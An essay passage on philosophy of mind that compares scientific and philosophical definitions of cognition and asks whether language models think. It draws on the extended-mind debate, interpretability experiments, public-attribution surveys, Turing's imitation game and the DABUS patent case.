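The journal Current Biology asked the eleven researchers to define cognition partly because rooks had dropped stones into a container of water until a floating worm rose within reach. This raised the question of whether the birds knew that a sinking stone displaces water.

Cecilia Heyes answers by separating two senses of "cognition". In the *liberal* sense, a process is cognitive if it handles information adaptively and scientists can usefully model it as computation. In the *conservative* sense, a process is cognitive only if it shares something fundamental with prized kinds of human thought. Such a process involves beliefs, desires and reasoning with sentence-like representations, and the thinker is typically conscious of it. Heyes says the rooks certainly have cognition in the liberal sense, but are no more likely to be reasoning than rats that press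 levers for food.

Nicky Clayton, who also works on these birds, thinks the best explanation of the experiments combines cognitive processes with associative learning, which is learning that one thing goes with another, such as a lever with food. Suddendorf would object to the contrast, because associative learning is cognition by Neisser's definition. So part of this disagreement is about the word "cognition". But Heyes and Clayton also seem to disagree about what happens in the birds, and further experiments could help resolve that.

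Some of the other contributors propose stricter tests. Tim Bayne considers a process cognitive to the extent that it uses concepts. A thinker must be able to recombine concepts and use them when the things they represent are absent. On his view, someone who can think "the lion wants to eat me" but not "I want to eat the lion" doesn't have the concepts involved, and neither does someone who can represent lions only while looking at one. Bayne admits that any definition of cognition probably involves some stipulation.

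Barbara Webb, who builds robots modelled on insects, defines cognition using a distinction from machine learning. A driver who turns left at the church because that has always worked is relying on a stored value for each action. A driver who knows how the streets connect can look ahead and find another way if the road is closed. Webb says that "Cognition is the ability to use a model", as the second driver does. This definition excludes a cricket walking towards a mate's song. It also excludes a bacterium changing course when the chemicals around it change, although biologists sometimes call that "decision making".

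Richard Byrne defines cognition as an approach to explaining behaviour by asking what information a creature represents. He thinks researchers should try this approach on every species, and that it is a mistake to ask which animals are cognitive. Bence Ölveczky would consider abandoning the word "cognition". He asked his colleagues what it meant and got answers as different as "requires learning" and "isn't a reflex". He suspects that scientists keep the word partly from habit and "human chauvinism".

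Heyes's conservative sense of cognition comes closest to the human-only thesis because it takes human thought as the standard. But a bee or a computer could meet that standard, and researchers would have to study the bee or the computer to find out whether it does.

### Starting from people or from living things

The philosopher Pamela Lyon distinguishes two approaches to cognition. An *anthropogenic* approach starts with human cognition and works towards a more general idea. A *biogenic* approach starts with what organisms have to do to survive and works up to humans. Lyon and Keijzer argue in *The Human Stain* that cognitive science has relied too heavily on the anthropogenic approach.

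Lyon and Keijzer compare starting with people when studying cognition to staining a sample. The Gram stain, a violet dye, made certain differences between bacteria easy to see, and biologists took these for a major natural division. Researchers later found that bacteria on either side of this division exchange genes and coordinate their behaviour. Lyon and Keijzer think that starting with people has similarly made a few features, such as language-like reasoning, look like the essence of cognition.

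There is still a good case for starting with people. Everyone agrees that humans have cognition, and we have words like "remember" because we needed them to talk about ourselves. But as Lyon and Keijzer stress, starting with people is a choice of method and doesn't commit anyone to a belief about what has cognition. They say that a researcher who starts there could work in artificial intelligence, or even believe that everything has a mind. Human cognition may turn out to be an unusual example. Premise 1 of the argument for the human-only thesis, that "cognition" names a human capacity, is plausible if it means only that we start with humans, but the argument needs it to mean that the word can't apply to anything else.

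The biogenic approach doesn't favour machines either. Lyon and Keijzer say that whether an engineer could build a machine with these processes is "beside the point". Some who take this approach do limit cognition to living things. *Grounding cognition* argues that all living organisms make decisions, because each has to control the processes that keep it going. It also lists alternatives, ranging from requiring a nervous system to restricting cognition to creatures with a neocortex, "or even to humans". *Reframing cognition* (2021) introduces basal cognition, a research programme that studies how simple organisms find what they need and avoid harm, in the hope of understanding how organisms that evolved later, including people, do similar things.

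### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have more often tried to decide first what counts as cognition. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* describes a "definition-first approach", which picks a feature that separates cognition from processes such as metabolism and then judges particular organisms by it. Philosophers call this feature the *mark of the cognitive*, and much of their debate about it concerns a thought experiment in which a man uses a notebook as his memory.

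In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their principle was that if we would call a process cognitive inside the head, we should also call it cognitive outside the head. For the notebook to count, they said, Otto has to have it with him, be able to consult it easily and trust it more or less automatically.

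Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, agree that a process isn't cognitive just because it is inside a skull. Some spiders digest their prey outside their bodies, and human cognition could have spread into the world in the same way. Adams and Aizawa think it hasn't, because notebooks and other tools fail two requirements.

One is that cognition involves *non-derived content*. The written word "dog" is about dogs only because English speakers use it that way, so it derives its content from them. A thought can be about a dog without anyone's agreement. Inga's memory has non-derived content, while the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people can read it.

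The other requirement is the right sort of causal process. When Francis Bacon tried to discover the nature of heat, he listed hot things, including sunlight, damp hay, horse dung and quicklime sprinkled with water, but no single process makes them all hot. Adams and Aizawa think similar behaviour can mislead us about cognition in the same way. Otto and Inga both find the address, but only Otto does it by turning pages and reading.

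The best example offered by defenders of the human-only thesis is a giant lookup table. A program could pass Turing's conversation test by storing every possible sensible conversation and looking up each reply. Its replies would be perfect, but the program would work out nothing. This is a good argument against defining cognition by behaviour alone. But the table fails to count as cognition because of how it produces its answers, and a person who recited replies from such a list without understanding them would fail for the same reason.

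The table is also impossible to build. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish, but with a few more lines of conversation, the sensible strings alone would far exceed that number. Language models can recite some passages they have memorized, but they can't be looking up everything they write.

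Adams and Aizawa also give a weaker example, chess computers. Grandmasters seem to consider very few moves, while the strongest programs of 2001 considered millions or billions. Adams and Aizawa conclude that what the programs do is not cognitive. They have shown that it isn't human chess thinking, but they need a further reason to say that it isn't thinking at all.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the idea that connecting a tool to a thinker makes the tool cognitive. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. Clark replied that a single neuron in a monkey's brain doesn't think either. He was claiming only that a notebook could be part of a system that thinks.

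Clark also imagined Martians who store exact images of printed pages in their heads and read them later. The stored text has only derived content, but we would surely call it part of the Martians' memory. So Adams and Aizawa ask too much if they require non-derived content in every part of a mind, though they can still reasonably require it somewhere in the whole. Menary (2010) objects that their definition is stipulative and that they have no theory of what gives a state its content.

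Neither side in this debate defends the human-only thesis. Adams and Aizawa say that a future computer running exactly the same program as a human brain would lack cognition unless its states had non-derived content. They would not exclude a computer whose states had such content.

### Why human details exclude Martians

People who have just heard a list of words tend to remember the beginning and the end better than the middle. Psychologists call these the primacy and recency effects. Adams and Aizawa point out that human memory follows many such regularities, and that address books, photo albums and strings around fingers don't. They conclude that no science is likely to cover human memory and all these tools together.

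This is a good reason for psychologists to study brains and address books separately, but a poor reason to put such details into the definition of memory. If we did, a Martian who could recall every word on the list equally well, and discuss them with us a week later, wouldn't count as having remembered any of them. This would be chauvinism in Block's sense, and it would also exclude any human whose memory was unusually even.

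We could instead define memory as storing information so that it can guide later action. By this definition the Martian has a memory, but Otto's notebook may also count as part of Otto's memory. Wheeler, who defends Clark and Chalmers's principle, argues that the principle does not concern fine details of human psychology such as recency effects.

The philosopher Mark Sprevak made the choice harder by imagining an alien that stores its memories as ink-marks inside its body. If we accept those ink-marks as memories, it is difficult to reject the same marks in Otto's notebook. According to Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Sprevak argued that this reasoning implies an absurdly large extended mind. As its title suggests, the blog post *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013) doubts that evolution would produce such aliens. Even if it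 wouldn't, an engineer could build something that stores its memories in the same way.

One can accept the Martian and still reject the notebook. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* suggests that a human belief has to be connected in the right way with the person's other states, including consciousness and deliberate judgement. The entries in a notebook may lack these connections. Martian states would have their own connections, which needn't match ours. This seems the best reply to Sprevak, but it doesn't exclude machines, because a machine whose states were richly connected would be more like the Martian than the notebook.

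Adams and Aizawa suggest giving the rival conceptions of cognition different labels and asking which of them will produce a science, rather than arguing over who gets to use the word. We could ask the same about machines by looking for regularities that hold for people, bees and language models but not for thermostats.

### Guest's definition of AI

Guest defines AI as a relationship in which artefacts appear to do human cognitive labour. This definition concerns how a machine relates to its users, not what it is like inside. The next step is to ask whether the relationship replaces, enhances or displaces what people do.

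A device's classification can depend on who uses it. A calculator harms a child who hasn't yet learned to add, because the child may never learn, but it doesn't harm an adult who already can. Guest classes the child's case as displacement, along with chatbots used for companionship and image generators used in place of artists. These distinctions are useful to a school deciding what to allow in lessons, and the school can apply them without settling whether calculators think.

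This is a definition of AI, so it doesn't specify what can have cognition. It leaves open whether an artefact that appears to do cognitive work really does it. Someone can hand over cognitive labour to a recipient that thinks, as a manager does when giving the accounts to a human assistant.

Guest makes separate claims about machines. In the version published in Behavioral Sciences in April 2026, Guest writes that hiding human cognition inside AI distorts our understanding of both. In the preprint, Guest says that users believe a machine thinks for itself because they can't see the workers behind it, that complex machines are just more of the same engineering, "unlike the biological and cognitive spheres", and that some human activities, such as science, can't be automated. Guest contrasts machines with "biological organisms", which would include bees, so even these claims don't amount to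 the human-only thesis. Guest also doesn't reject the view that cognition is a kind of computation.

Guest bases part of the argument on the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a person hidden inside. Low-paid workers now prepare data for language models and correct the models' answers, and Guest is right that companies say too little about them. But the person inside the Turk chose each move during the game, whereas the workers who rated a chatbot's answers last year are not choosing its words today.

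Guest also argues that adding more logic gates to a computer doesn't make it think, just as extending a road never turns it into something else. A brain, though, is also made of many similar parts, none of which understands a sentence. Guest says biology is different in this respect, but the comparison with roads doesn't explain why.

The most important reason concerns evidence. Guest argues that if researchers test a neural network with methods designed for people and animals, they assume that its psychological standing is comparable to theirs, and so beg the question. The warning applies to anyone who takes a high score as proof of a human-like process, since the lookup table would also get a perfect score. But researchers can test a subject without assuming that it will pass. Those who gave bumblebees a ball didn't have to assume that bees understand goals, and they used the magnet to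 rule out a simpler explanation.

*Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from cognitive science and AI research and reaches nearly the opposite view, challenging the assumed divide between human and artificial cognition. Guest could answer that parallels between the two are only correlations. To test whether they are more than that, researchers have to change something inside a model and see what happens.

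### What happens inside a language model

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, a prompt that ended "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with Texas, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model was using the pattern to get its answer, whereas the classifier that Wang and colleagues trained to detect grammatical sentences could show only that the information was there.

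Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a pattern for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. The model then ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So it seems to have been working towards a word it hadn't written. This is some evidence of the looking ahead that Webb requires, though choosing a rhyme is much simpler than planning a route. The researchers' methods also gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

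It is harder to say whether the Texas pattern has *non-derived* content. A critic may argue that its content is derived because the model learned only from words, which mean what they do by convention. Adams and Aizawa reject a similar argument about people. They see no reason to conclude that a thought about a road sign gets its meaning from convention just because the sign does. They add that nobody could give a brain state its meaning by agreement, since we don't know which state to pick. No engineer assigned the Texas pattern its meaning either, and researchers had to discover what it stood for.

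The answer then depends on what gives an internal state its content, which philosophers dispute. If an internal state is about Texas because it has acquired the function of carrying information about Texas, the model's pattern may qualify. If the state must be causally connected to Texas itself in the right way, the pattern may not qualify, because the model is connected to Texas only through what people have written. If content requires the physical powers of a brain, as Searle thinks, more experiments like these won't help settle the question.

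### Applying the definitions

The table compares the definitions on six cases. The last is an LLM agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Guest's definition isn't in the table because it doesn't define cognition.

| Definition | Adult human | Bee | Plant | Thermostat | Giant lookup table | Current LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neisser: processing sensory input | yes | yes | arguably | barely | barely | yes, if text counts as sensory input |
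| Shettleworth, as written | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Shettleworth, with "systems" for "animals" | yes | yes | yes | arguably | arguably | yes |
| Heyes's conservative sense: reasoning | yes | doubtful | no | no | no | disputed |
| Bayne: concepts | yes | disputed | no | no | no | disputed |
| Webb: using a model | yes | probably | no good evidence | no | no | probably |
| *Grounding cognition*: living organisms | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
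| Adams and Aizawa: non-derived content and the right processes | yes | probably | doubtful | no | no | disputed |
| Human-only thesis | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

A Venus flytrap usually closes only if an insect touches its hairs twice within about twenty seconds, so it must store a trace of the first touch. That is enough to meet the broad definitions of cognition, but it isn't much like using a model. A thermostat also takes in information and acts on it. Anyone who uses the widened version of Shettleworth's definition to show that language models have cognition may therefore have to accept that thermostats have it too, which is the fault Block called liberalism.

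Some disputes about the LLM agent are factual. Bayne's test requires a model to recombine its concepts and to use them when the things they stand for are absent. The Texas experiment is evidence for the second ability, but a critic could say that "Dallas" triggered the pattern by simple association. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same pattern has the right effect in many unfamiliar sentences. Such experiments would not settle other disputes, including the one about content and the one about whether text counts as sensory input.

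In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner proposes that behaviour under cognitive control tends to show a cluster of characteristic properties. We could then ask how many of them a bee or an agent has, without needing one property that settles every case.

### What a human-only definition would do to research on animals

The human-only definition is the only one in the table with a "no" for bees. Every other row has at least "doubtful". Its entry for chimpanzees would also be "no", although Suddendorf and colleagues found that chimpanzees can make inferences by exclusion. For example, if food is in one of two cups and the first is empty, it must be in the second. The human-only definition would count this inference as reasoning in a human child but not in a chimpanzee, so psychologists would need a new word for what the two have in common.

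The experiments could continue under the new word, but the old definition might still influence which ones people thought worth doing. Lyon and Keijzer describe how this happened with the wasp *Sphex*, which leaves its prey at the entrance to its burrow while it goes in to inspect it. According to a story from 1879, if someone moves the prey a little, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, like a machine repeating a routine. Cognitive scientists used the story as a reason to ignore simple animals, but later experiments showed that the wasp's behaviour was more complicated.

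Medical research also relies on comparisons with animals. Michael Shadlen, another contributor to Bayne and colleagues, studies processes such as decision-making and attention in animals, partly because he suspects that these elements of cognition break down in many human disorders. A finding in monkeys is useful to patients only if monkeys and humans share the relevant mechanism, and calling that mechanism cognition in one species but not the other would make the similarity harder to see.

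Some scientists have come close to recommending the human-only definition. Lyon and Keijzer quote J. S. Kennedy, a former professor of animal behaviour, who wrote in 1992 that the mind-body problem would be nearer a solution if scientists stopped assuming that other animals have minds and treated it as an exclusively human problem. But researchers who want to know how human reasoning evolved have to compare it with the abilities of other animals, and under this definition those animals have no reasoning to compare.

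## How people use the word "think", and how its meaning can change

Most people who use the word "think" have never read a scientific definition of cognition. If the human-only thesis is a claim about what they mean by it, we can check the thesis against what they say. If they mean something that only humans can do, they should reject "the chatbot thinks" as firmly as they reject "the bachelor is married", without first considering how good the chatbot is.

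Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think with a Gallup poll, but pollsters have since tried something similar. YouGov asked Americans whether AI is able to think better or worse than the average person, and 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. When the comparison was with the average toddler, "better" led "worse" by 45 points. These answers suggest that respondents didn't find the question senseless, though it presupposes that AI can think, and someone who believes it can't might have answered "worse". Studies in which people can give a machine the lowest possible rating are more informative.

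### What people attribute to robots and chatbots

McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, told participants about a company that builds robot babies out of silicon and steel. The robots look and behave so much like newborns that people can't tell the difference over a full day. The company also makes robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps. Participants then read, for example, that a bee stings both Jane, a two-week-old baby, and her robot double, Jane-R. They rated how strongly they agreed that each feels pain, on a six-point scale. Other questions were about itches, warmth and pressure.

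The 81 people who passed the comprehension questions gave the robots much lower ratings than the living things, although both behaved the same way. They were even more willing to attribute feelings to a Venus flytrap than to a robot baby. In a second experiment with 170 people, those who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to be less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, so the result doesn't look like a snap reaction.

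This is good evidence that many people think feeling depends on what a thing is made of. It doesn't support the human-only thesis, because participants credited koalas with feelings too, and nobody asked them whether Jane-R could work anything out. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that a difference in material may stop us from attributing pain to a robot, but not from attributing beliefs and intentions to it. They also deny that the meaning of "consciousness" requires a biological body.

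Later studies fit that suggestion. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 American adults short descriptions of things ranging from a rock to an adult human, including 14 AI systems. Participants rated how well each thing can plan and control itself, and how much it can feel pain and pleasure. Cicero, a program that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy, was rated highest of the AIs for planning and self-control, about level with a toddler. Jennie, a robot puppy, was rated lowest of the AIs for planning and self-control but highest for pain and pleasure. ChatGPT's rating for pain and pleasure didn't differ significantly from a rock's.

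Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked 470 American adults to rate how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The researchers grouped capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. "Reasoning about things" and "knowing things" were in a highly rated group, along with memory and computation. "Having thoughts" was in a low-rated group with emotions, free will and self-awareness.

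This split makes it harder to say what people mean by "think". Perhaps "reasoning" makes them consider what a system can do, while "having thoughts" suggests a stream of experience. If so, someone might answer "Does it think?" either way, depending on which came to mind. The high average for the group that includes reasoning also needs careful interpretation, because hardly anyone would deny that a computer can do computations.

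In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants and animals on a group of capacities that Stone labels "Thinking". Participants in a study by Ladak and colleagues had rated ChatGPT below an ant on planning and self-control. Both results could be right if people don't mean planning and self-control when they say ChatGPT is good at thinking.

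| Study | Participants | Thinking, reasoning or planning | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin and Rose | 81 and 170 | no question on this | robots far below living things that behave the same way |
| Ladak and colleagues | 975 | AIs 22 to 39 out of 100; adult human 94 | AIs 5 to 17 out of 100; adult human 97 |
| Chen and colleagues | 470 | 4.6 out of 7 for the group that includes reasoning | 1.8 out of 7 for the group that includes emotions; 1.1 for bodily states |
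| Stone | 529 | ChatGPT above infants and animals, below adults | ChatGPT below infants, animals and adults |

Survey results about consciousness vary a great deal with the question asked. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of 300 US residents in which 67% attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 10% believed that ChatGPT was sentient. The larger figure includes people who attributed only a little consciousness to ChatGPT. Neither figure measures whether people believe that ChatGPT reasons, and the low ratings for pain don't either.

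### Do people mean it literally?

A defender of the human-only thesis can reply that the participants were speaking loosely, as we do when we say a car doesn't want to start. In *Behaviourism's Revenge*, Shevlin (2025) calls this ironic anthropomorphism, in contrast to the unironic kind, which a speaker would stand by on reflection. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) mentions other attitudes between make-believe and belief, and notes that nobody has systematically studied which of them people have towards chatbots.

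Some of the ratings probably reflect loose use. Ladak and colleagues' participants rated a corporation far above any AI for planning and self-control, and many would presumably say that a corporation plans only in the sense that its managers do. But we call computers grumpy almost as readily as we say they are thinking, so participants who were speaking figuratively should also have given high ratings for feelings, which they did not.

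Perhaps only the cognitive words have acquired a weaker sense, so that "reasoning", in a survey about computers, means something like "producing sensible answers". In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta, whose answers were often wrong or self-contradictory. Participants who rated language models higher on reasoning and similar capacities agreed with Theta more often, while ratings for emotional capacities didn't predict agreement. So the ratings seem to reflect real expectations, but someone who took "reasoning" to mean producing sensible answers would have the same expectations.

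Researchers could ask participants directly whether a model reasons or only does something that looks like reasoning. They could ask the same about a thermostat, to identify participants who choose the literal option for everything. A better test would adapt McLaughlin and Rose's story. Suppose Jane is eight and Jane-R still behaves exactly as she does. Both know there is a sweet under one of two cups, see that the first cup is empty, and reach for the other. If people said Jane had reasoned and Jane-R hadn't, their use of the word would depend on something other than behaviour, such as material or origin. If they gave both the same rating, we could explain the result as loose use only by supposing they were speaking loosely about Jane too.

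Existing experiments count against the claim that people exclude machines by definition. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants first watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as companions. They rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.0, compared with 4.5 among other participants. If people excluded machines by definition, a short video could not change their ratings, just as it could not persuade them that some bachelors are married. But opinions don't always change so easily. Stone found that it made no difference whether a news story described ChatGPT in human or computational terms.

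In the second experiment, some participants used Theta before giving their ratings. Among those who had watched the companion video, Theta users rated language models' cognitive capacities lower than non-users did, at 5.4 against 5.8. This result is tentative because there was no clear difference across all the groups together. If it holds up, people think less of a machine's reasoning after seeing it give bad answers. That would mean they treat performance as evidence, which step 4 of the argument for the human-only thesis rules out.

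The thesis poorly describes how American adults use "reason". It might better describe how they use "has thoughts", but people can also give a low rating because they believe that today's language models don't have thoughts. To find out whether people exclude machines by definition, researchers have to ask what a machine *could* do. Livengood and Sytsma asked this about robots in a small survey, and their respondents were divided.

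### Turing's replacement and his prediction

Turing avoided the problem of usage by replacing "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He later narrowed this to whether we can imagine a digital computer that would do well. The typed messages keep the machine's looks and voice out of the contest, and Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh.

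Turing recognized that the imitation game is unfair to machines. A machine might do something we ought to call thinking, but lose because it is very different from what people do. Turing considered this a very strong objection, but said it needn't trouble us if some machine can play well anyway. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. A machine may have to make mistakes like this to pass for a person. Doing well at the game is therefore a poor definition of thinking, and Turing didn't offer it as one. He considered the original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

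Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He was optimistic about both the date and the storage. Even the smaller Llama 3 model takes up about a hundred times as much space at its usual precision. But Shevlin reports that in recent large-scale tests, people mistook language models for humans almost half the time.

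Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". In 2003, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in an Encyclopaedia Britannica article that machines of the late twentieth century could think and remember. McLaughlin and Rose quoted his sentence in 2018 to contradict it. They pointed out that if it were true, the field of AI would have had its Holy Grail for decades. They wanted anyone who uses "thinking" in a special technical sense to say so.

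The prediction is about half right today. A programmer who says that the model is still thinking is unlikely to hear an objection from a colleague, and when the Associated Press denied that AI systems think, people contradicted it. But Lim and many others would still contradict anyone who seriously asserted that AI systems think, so both the claim and its denial are now likely to be disputed.

Turing mentioned both the use of words and educated opinion, and these can change separately. People might come to say that machines think because they have learned something about machines, which would be a change of opinion, or because "think" has taken on a weaker meaning. In the second case, those who denied in 1950 that a machine could think needn't have been wrong.

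### Computers, aeroplanes and submarines

Turing wrote his paper while the word "computer" was changing its meaning. Observatories had long employed people called computers to calculate their tables. Turing explained a digital computer as a machine meant to do whatever a "human computer" could do. He described the human computer as someone who follows rules from a book, has no authority to depart from them and has an unlimited supply of paper. He needed the words "human" and "digital" to distinguish the people from the machines.

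In 1900, someone could have argued that no machine could be a computer because "computer" was the name of a human job. This would have been a fair point about the job title, but a poor reason to think that no machine could do the work. Engineers later discovered how to build machines that did it. Speakers gradually came to call those machines computers, a separate step that required no further discovery. Today the word applies to a laptop playing a film but not to a person doing long division. If "think" does exclude machines at present, that may be only a fact about how people use the word.

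The meaning of "fly" needed less adjustment. The King James Bible of 1611 already mentions "the arrow that flieth by day", so the word fitted aeroplanes when they appeared. It was a factual question whether a heavy machine could take off and stay up under its own power, and engineers answered it by building one. Anyone who had believed that only living things could do this was wrong about machines.

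English speakers say that submarines sail and dive, but not usually that they swim. We already know how submarines move, so asking whether they swim would not teach us anything more about them. Russian has one verb, *plavat'*, for both fish and ships, but this doesn't mean that Russian submarines do something British ones don't. English speakers could also decide to say that submarines swim, without getting any fact about submarines wrong.

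People who think the question about machines is equally empty often quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Shevlin dates the remark to 1986 and quotes him as saying that whether a computer can think is "no more interesting" than whether a submarine can swim. But Dijkstra (1984), in *The threats to computing science*, a talk in Austin, Texas, had already called Turing's question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was complaining that Turing, along with John von Neumann, who compared computers with brains, had left computing scientists confused about their subject. Later in the talk he mocked a company for advertising "Thought Processors", so people who say that machines think can't easily claim his support.

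The comparison with submarines doesn't work because we know much less about language models. Researchers can still explain only part of what happens inside these models, so much of the dispute about whether they reason is about facts. Putnam's claim that we need a decision and not a discovery applies, if at all, to any disagreement that remains once we know those facts.

### Words like "water"

Even if all speakers agreed about which things think, they could be mistaken without misusing the word. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that some words, which philosophers call natural-kind words, get their meaning from samples. People in 1700 called the stuff in rivers and rain "water" without knowing that it was H2O. On this view, their word already applied only to H2O, because it named whatever substance the samples were made of. A clear, drinkable liquid on another planet wouldn't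 be water if its chemical make-up were different, even if every visitor called it that.

Samples determine which kind of thing a word names, and we then have to investigate where else that kind occurs. Our first samples of water all came from the Earth, but there is also water in comets. Similarly, our best-known samples of thinking are human, but this doesn't establish the human-only thesis. If the process that goes on when an accountant finds an error also goes on in a crow, or could go on in a machine, then "thinking" applies there too.

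Kripke added that water couldn't have been anything other than H2O, even though chemists had to discover that it was H2O. If neuroscientists discovered that thinking is a certain process in living cells, it might likewise be impossible for a silicon machine to think, however well it talked. But that conclusion would depend on laboratory results, not on what speakers already mean by "think".

It is doubtful that "think" works like "water". "Clock" doesn't, because it applies to devices for telling the time whether they contain a pendulum or a quartz crystal. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and jewellers went on using the word for both. McLaughlin and Rose's participants seem to have treated pain a little like water, since the material mattered so much to them. The later studies suggest that people treat reasoning more like a clock, but this is a guess until someone runs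 an experiment like the one with Jane and the cups. None of these comparisons implies that "think" applies only to humans by definition.

### Could users settle the matter?

Shevlin asks whether the public could settle the question of machine consciousness by coming to treat machines as conscious. He expects more and more users to believe sincerely that their AI companions are conscious, while scientists go on disagreeing about what consciousness is. He then considers the view that extending the word to machines "by popular fiat" might be the only resolution we need.

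The obvious objection is that a majority can be wrong. Shevlin notes that climatologists would have no reason to change their theories if most people stopped believing that humans are warming the planet. He answers the objection by arguing that believers and sceptics about climate change can in principle agree on what to measure, whereas consciousness researchers disagree about what they are trying to explain. This may explain why experts can't correct the public, but it doesn't show that the public is right.

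Shevlin would take public attitudes into account when deciding whether a machine is conscious, but he wouldn't let them settle the question. He finds it hard to believe that a lobster's suffering in boiling water is a matter of interpretation. It is also unclear whose attitudes should count. He cites a survey across more than seventy countries in which Arabic-speaking respondents largely rejected machine consciousness and southern Europeans were markedly more open to it. Whether a chatbot is conscious presumably doesn't depend on which of these regions it is in.

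Public opinion may not be moving steadily in one direction either. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), also by Shevlin, describes a striking increase in people's attributions of mentality to AI. But Chen and colleagues found that ratings of language models' cognitive capacities were slightly lower in August 2025 (5.2) than in November 2024 (5.6). The two samples weren't quite comparable, because the researchers screened the earlier one by knowledge of AI and the later one by how often people used language models.

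*Deflating Deflationism*, which Shevlin co-wrote, calls people "inflationists" if they think at least some attributions of mental states to language models are warranted. Whether an attribution is warranted is a different question from how many people make it, so an inflationist could be right while in a small minority.

Shevlin's suggestion is more plausible for thinking than for consciousness, because less depends on it morally and more of the dispute is about words. Speakers determine what words mean, so if almost everyone said that machines think, and meant it literally, a dictionary that restricted the word to humans would be out of date, like one that still defined a computer as a person. But how people use the word doesn't change what machines do, whether most people say that machines think or refuse to say it. Similarly, if everyone called a dog's tail a leg, the sentence "dogs have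 five legs" would be true, but dogs would still walk on four of them.

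## Definitions that settle the question in advance

Redefining "leg" would do little harm if everybody knew the new meaning, but a definition does more harm when someone uses it to win an argument about something else. People on both sides of the dispute about machine thought have done this.

### Two ways to win by definition

An argument begs the question when one of its premises assumes the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that photographs can't be art because all art is handmade and photographs aren't. The argument is valid, but people who think photographs can be art don't believe that all art is handmade, and the argument gives them no reason to believe it. The argument for the human-only thesis has the same fault if its first premise means that only humans can have cognition and has no independent support.

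In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a subtler method, the *persuasive definition*, which changes what a word applies to while keeping the praise or blame that goes with it. In his example, two people discuss a friend who has had little schooling and makes grammatical mistakes, but has a sensitive and original imagination. One says that the friend lacks culture. The other answers that culture, in the true sense of the word, *is* imaginative sensitivity. They already agree about what the friend is like. The second speaker is using the word "culture" to get people to admire imagination as much as they have admired wide reading.

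Stevenson noticed that "true" and "real" often introduce definitions of this kind. Lim's statement that machines lack "true intelligence" may be one, and so may the opposite statement that real intelligence is just the ability to solve problems. Either could be a good proposal, just as imagination may well deserve more admiration than wide reading, but we need a reason to accept it.

A speaker can legitimately stipulate what a word means if they declare the definition and it serves a stated purpose, as Guest's definition of AI does. They also have to remember afterwards that they are using the word in a special sense.

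### Why a machine can't be an inventor

Patent law provides an example. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for US patents on two inventions and named his program DABUS as the sole inventor. The Patent Office refused to consider the applications, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that Congress meant a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In November 2025 the Patent Office issued new guidance on AI-assisted inventions, which kept the rule that only a natural person can be an inventor and treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment.

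This definition of an inventor excludes every machine, whatever it can do. It is also sensible in law. An inventor has to sign a declaration and can transfer rights to an employer, so a patent office needs to know which people to deal with. If lawmakers decided another arrangement would work better, they could change the definition without learning anything new about computers.

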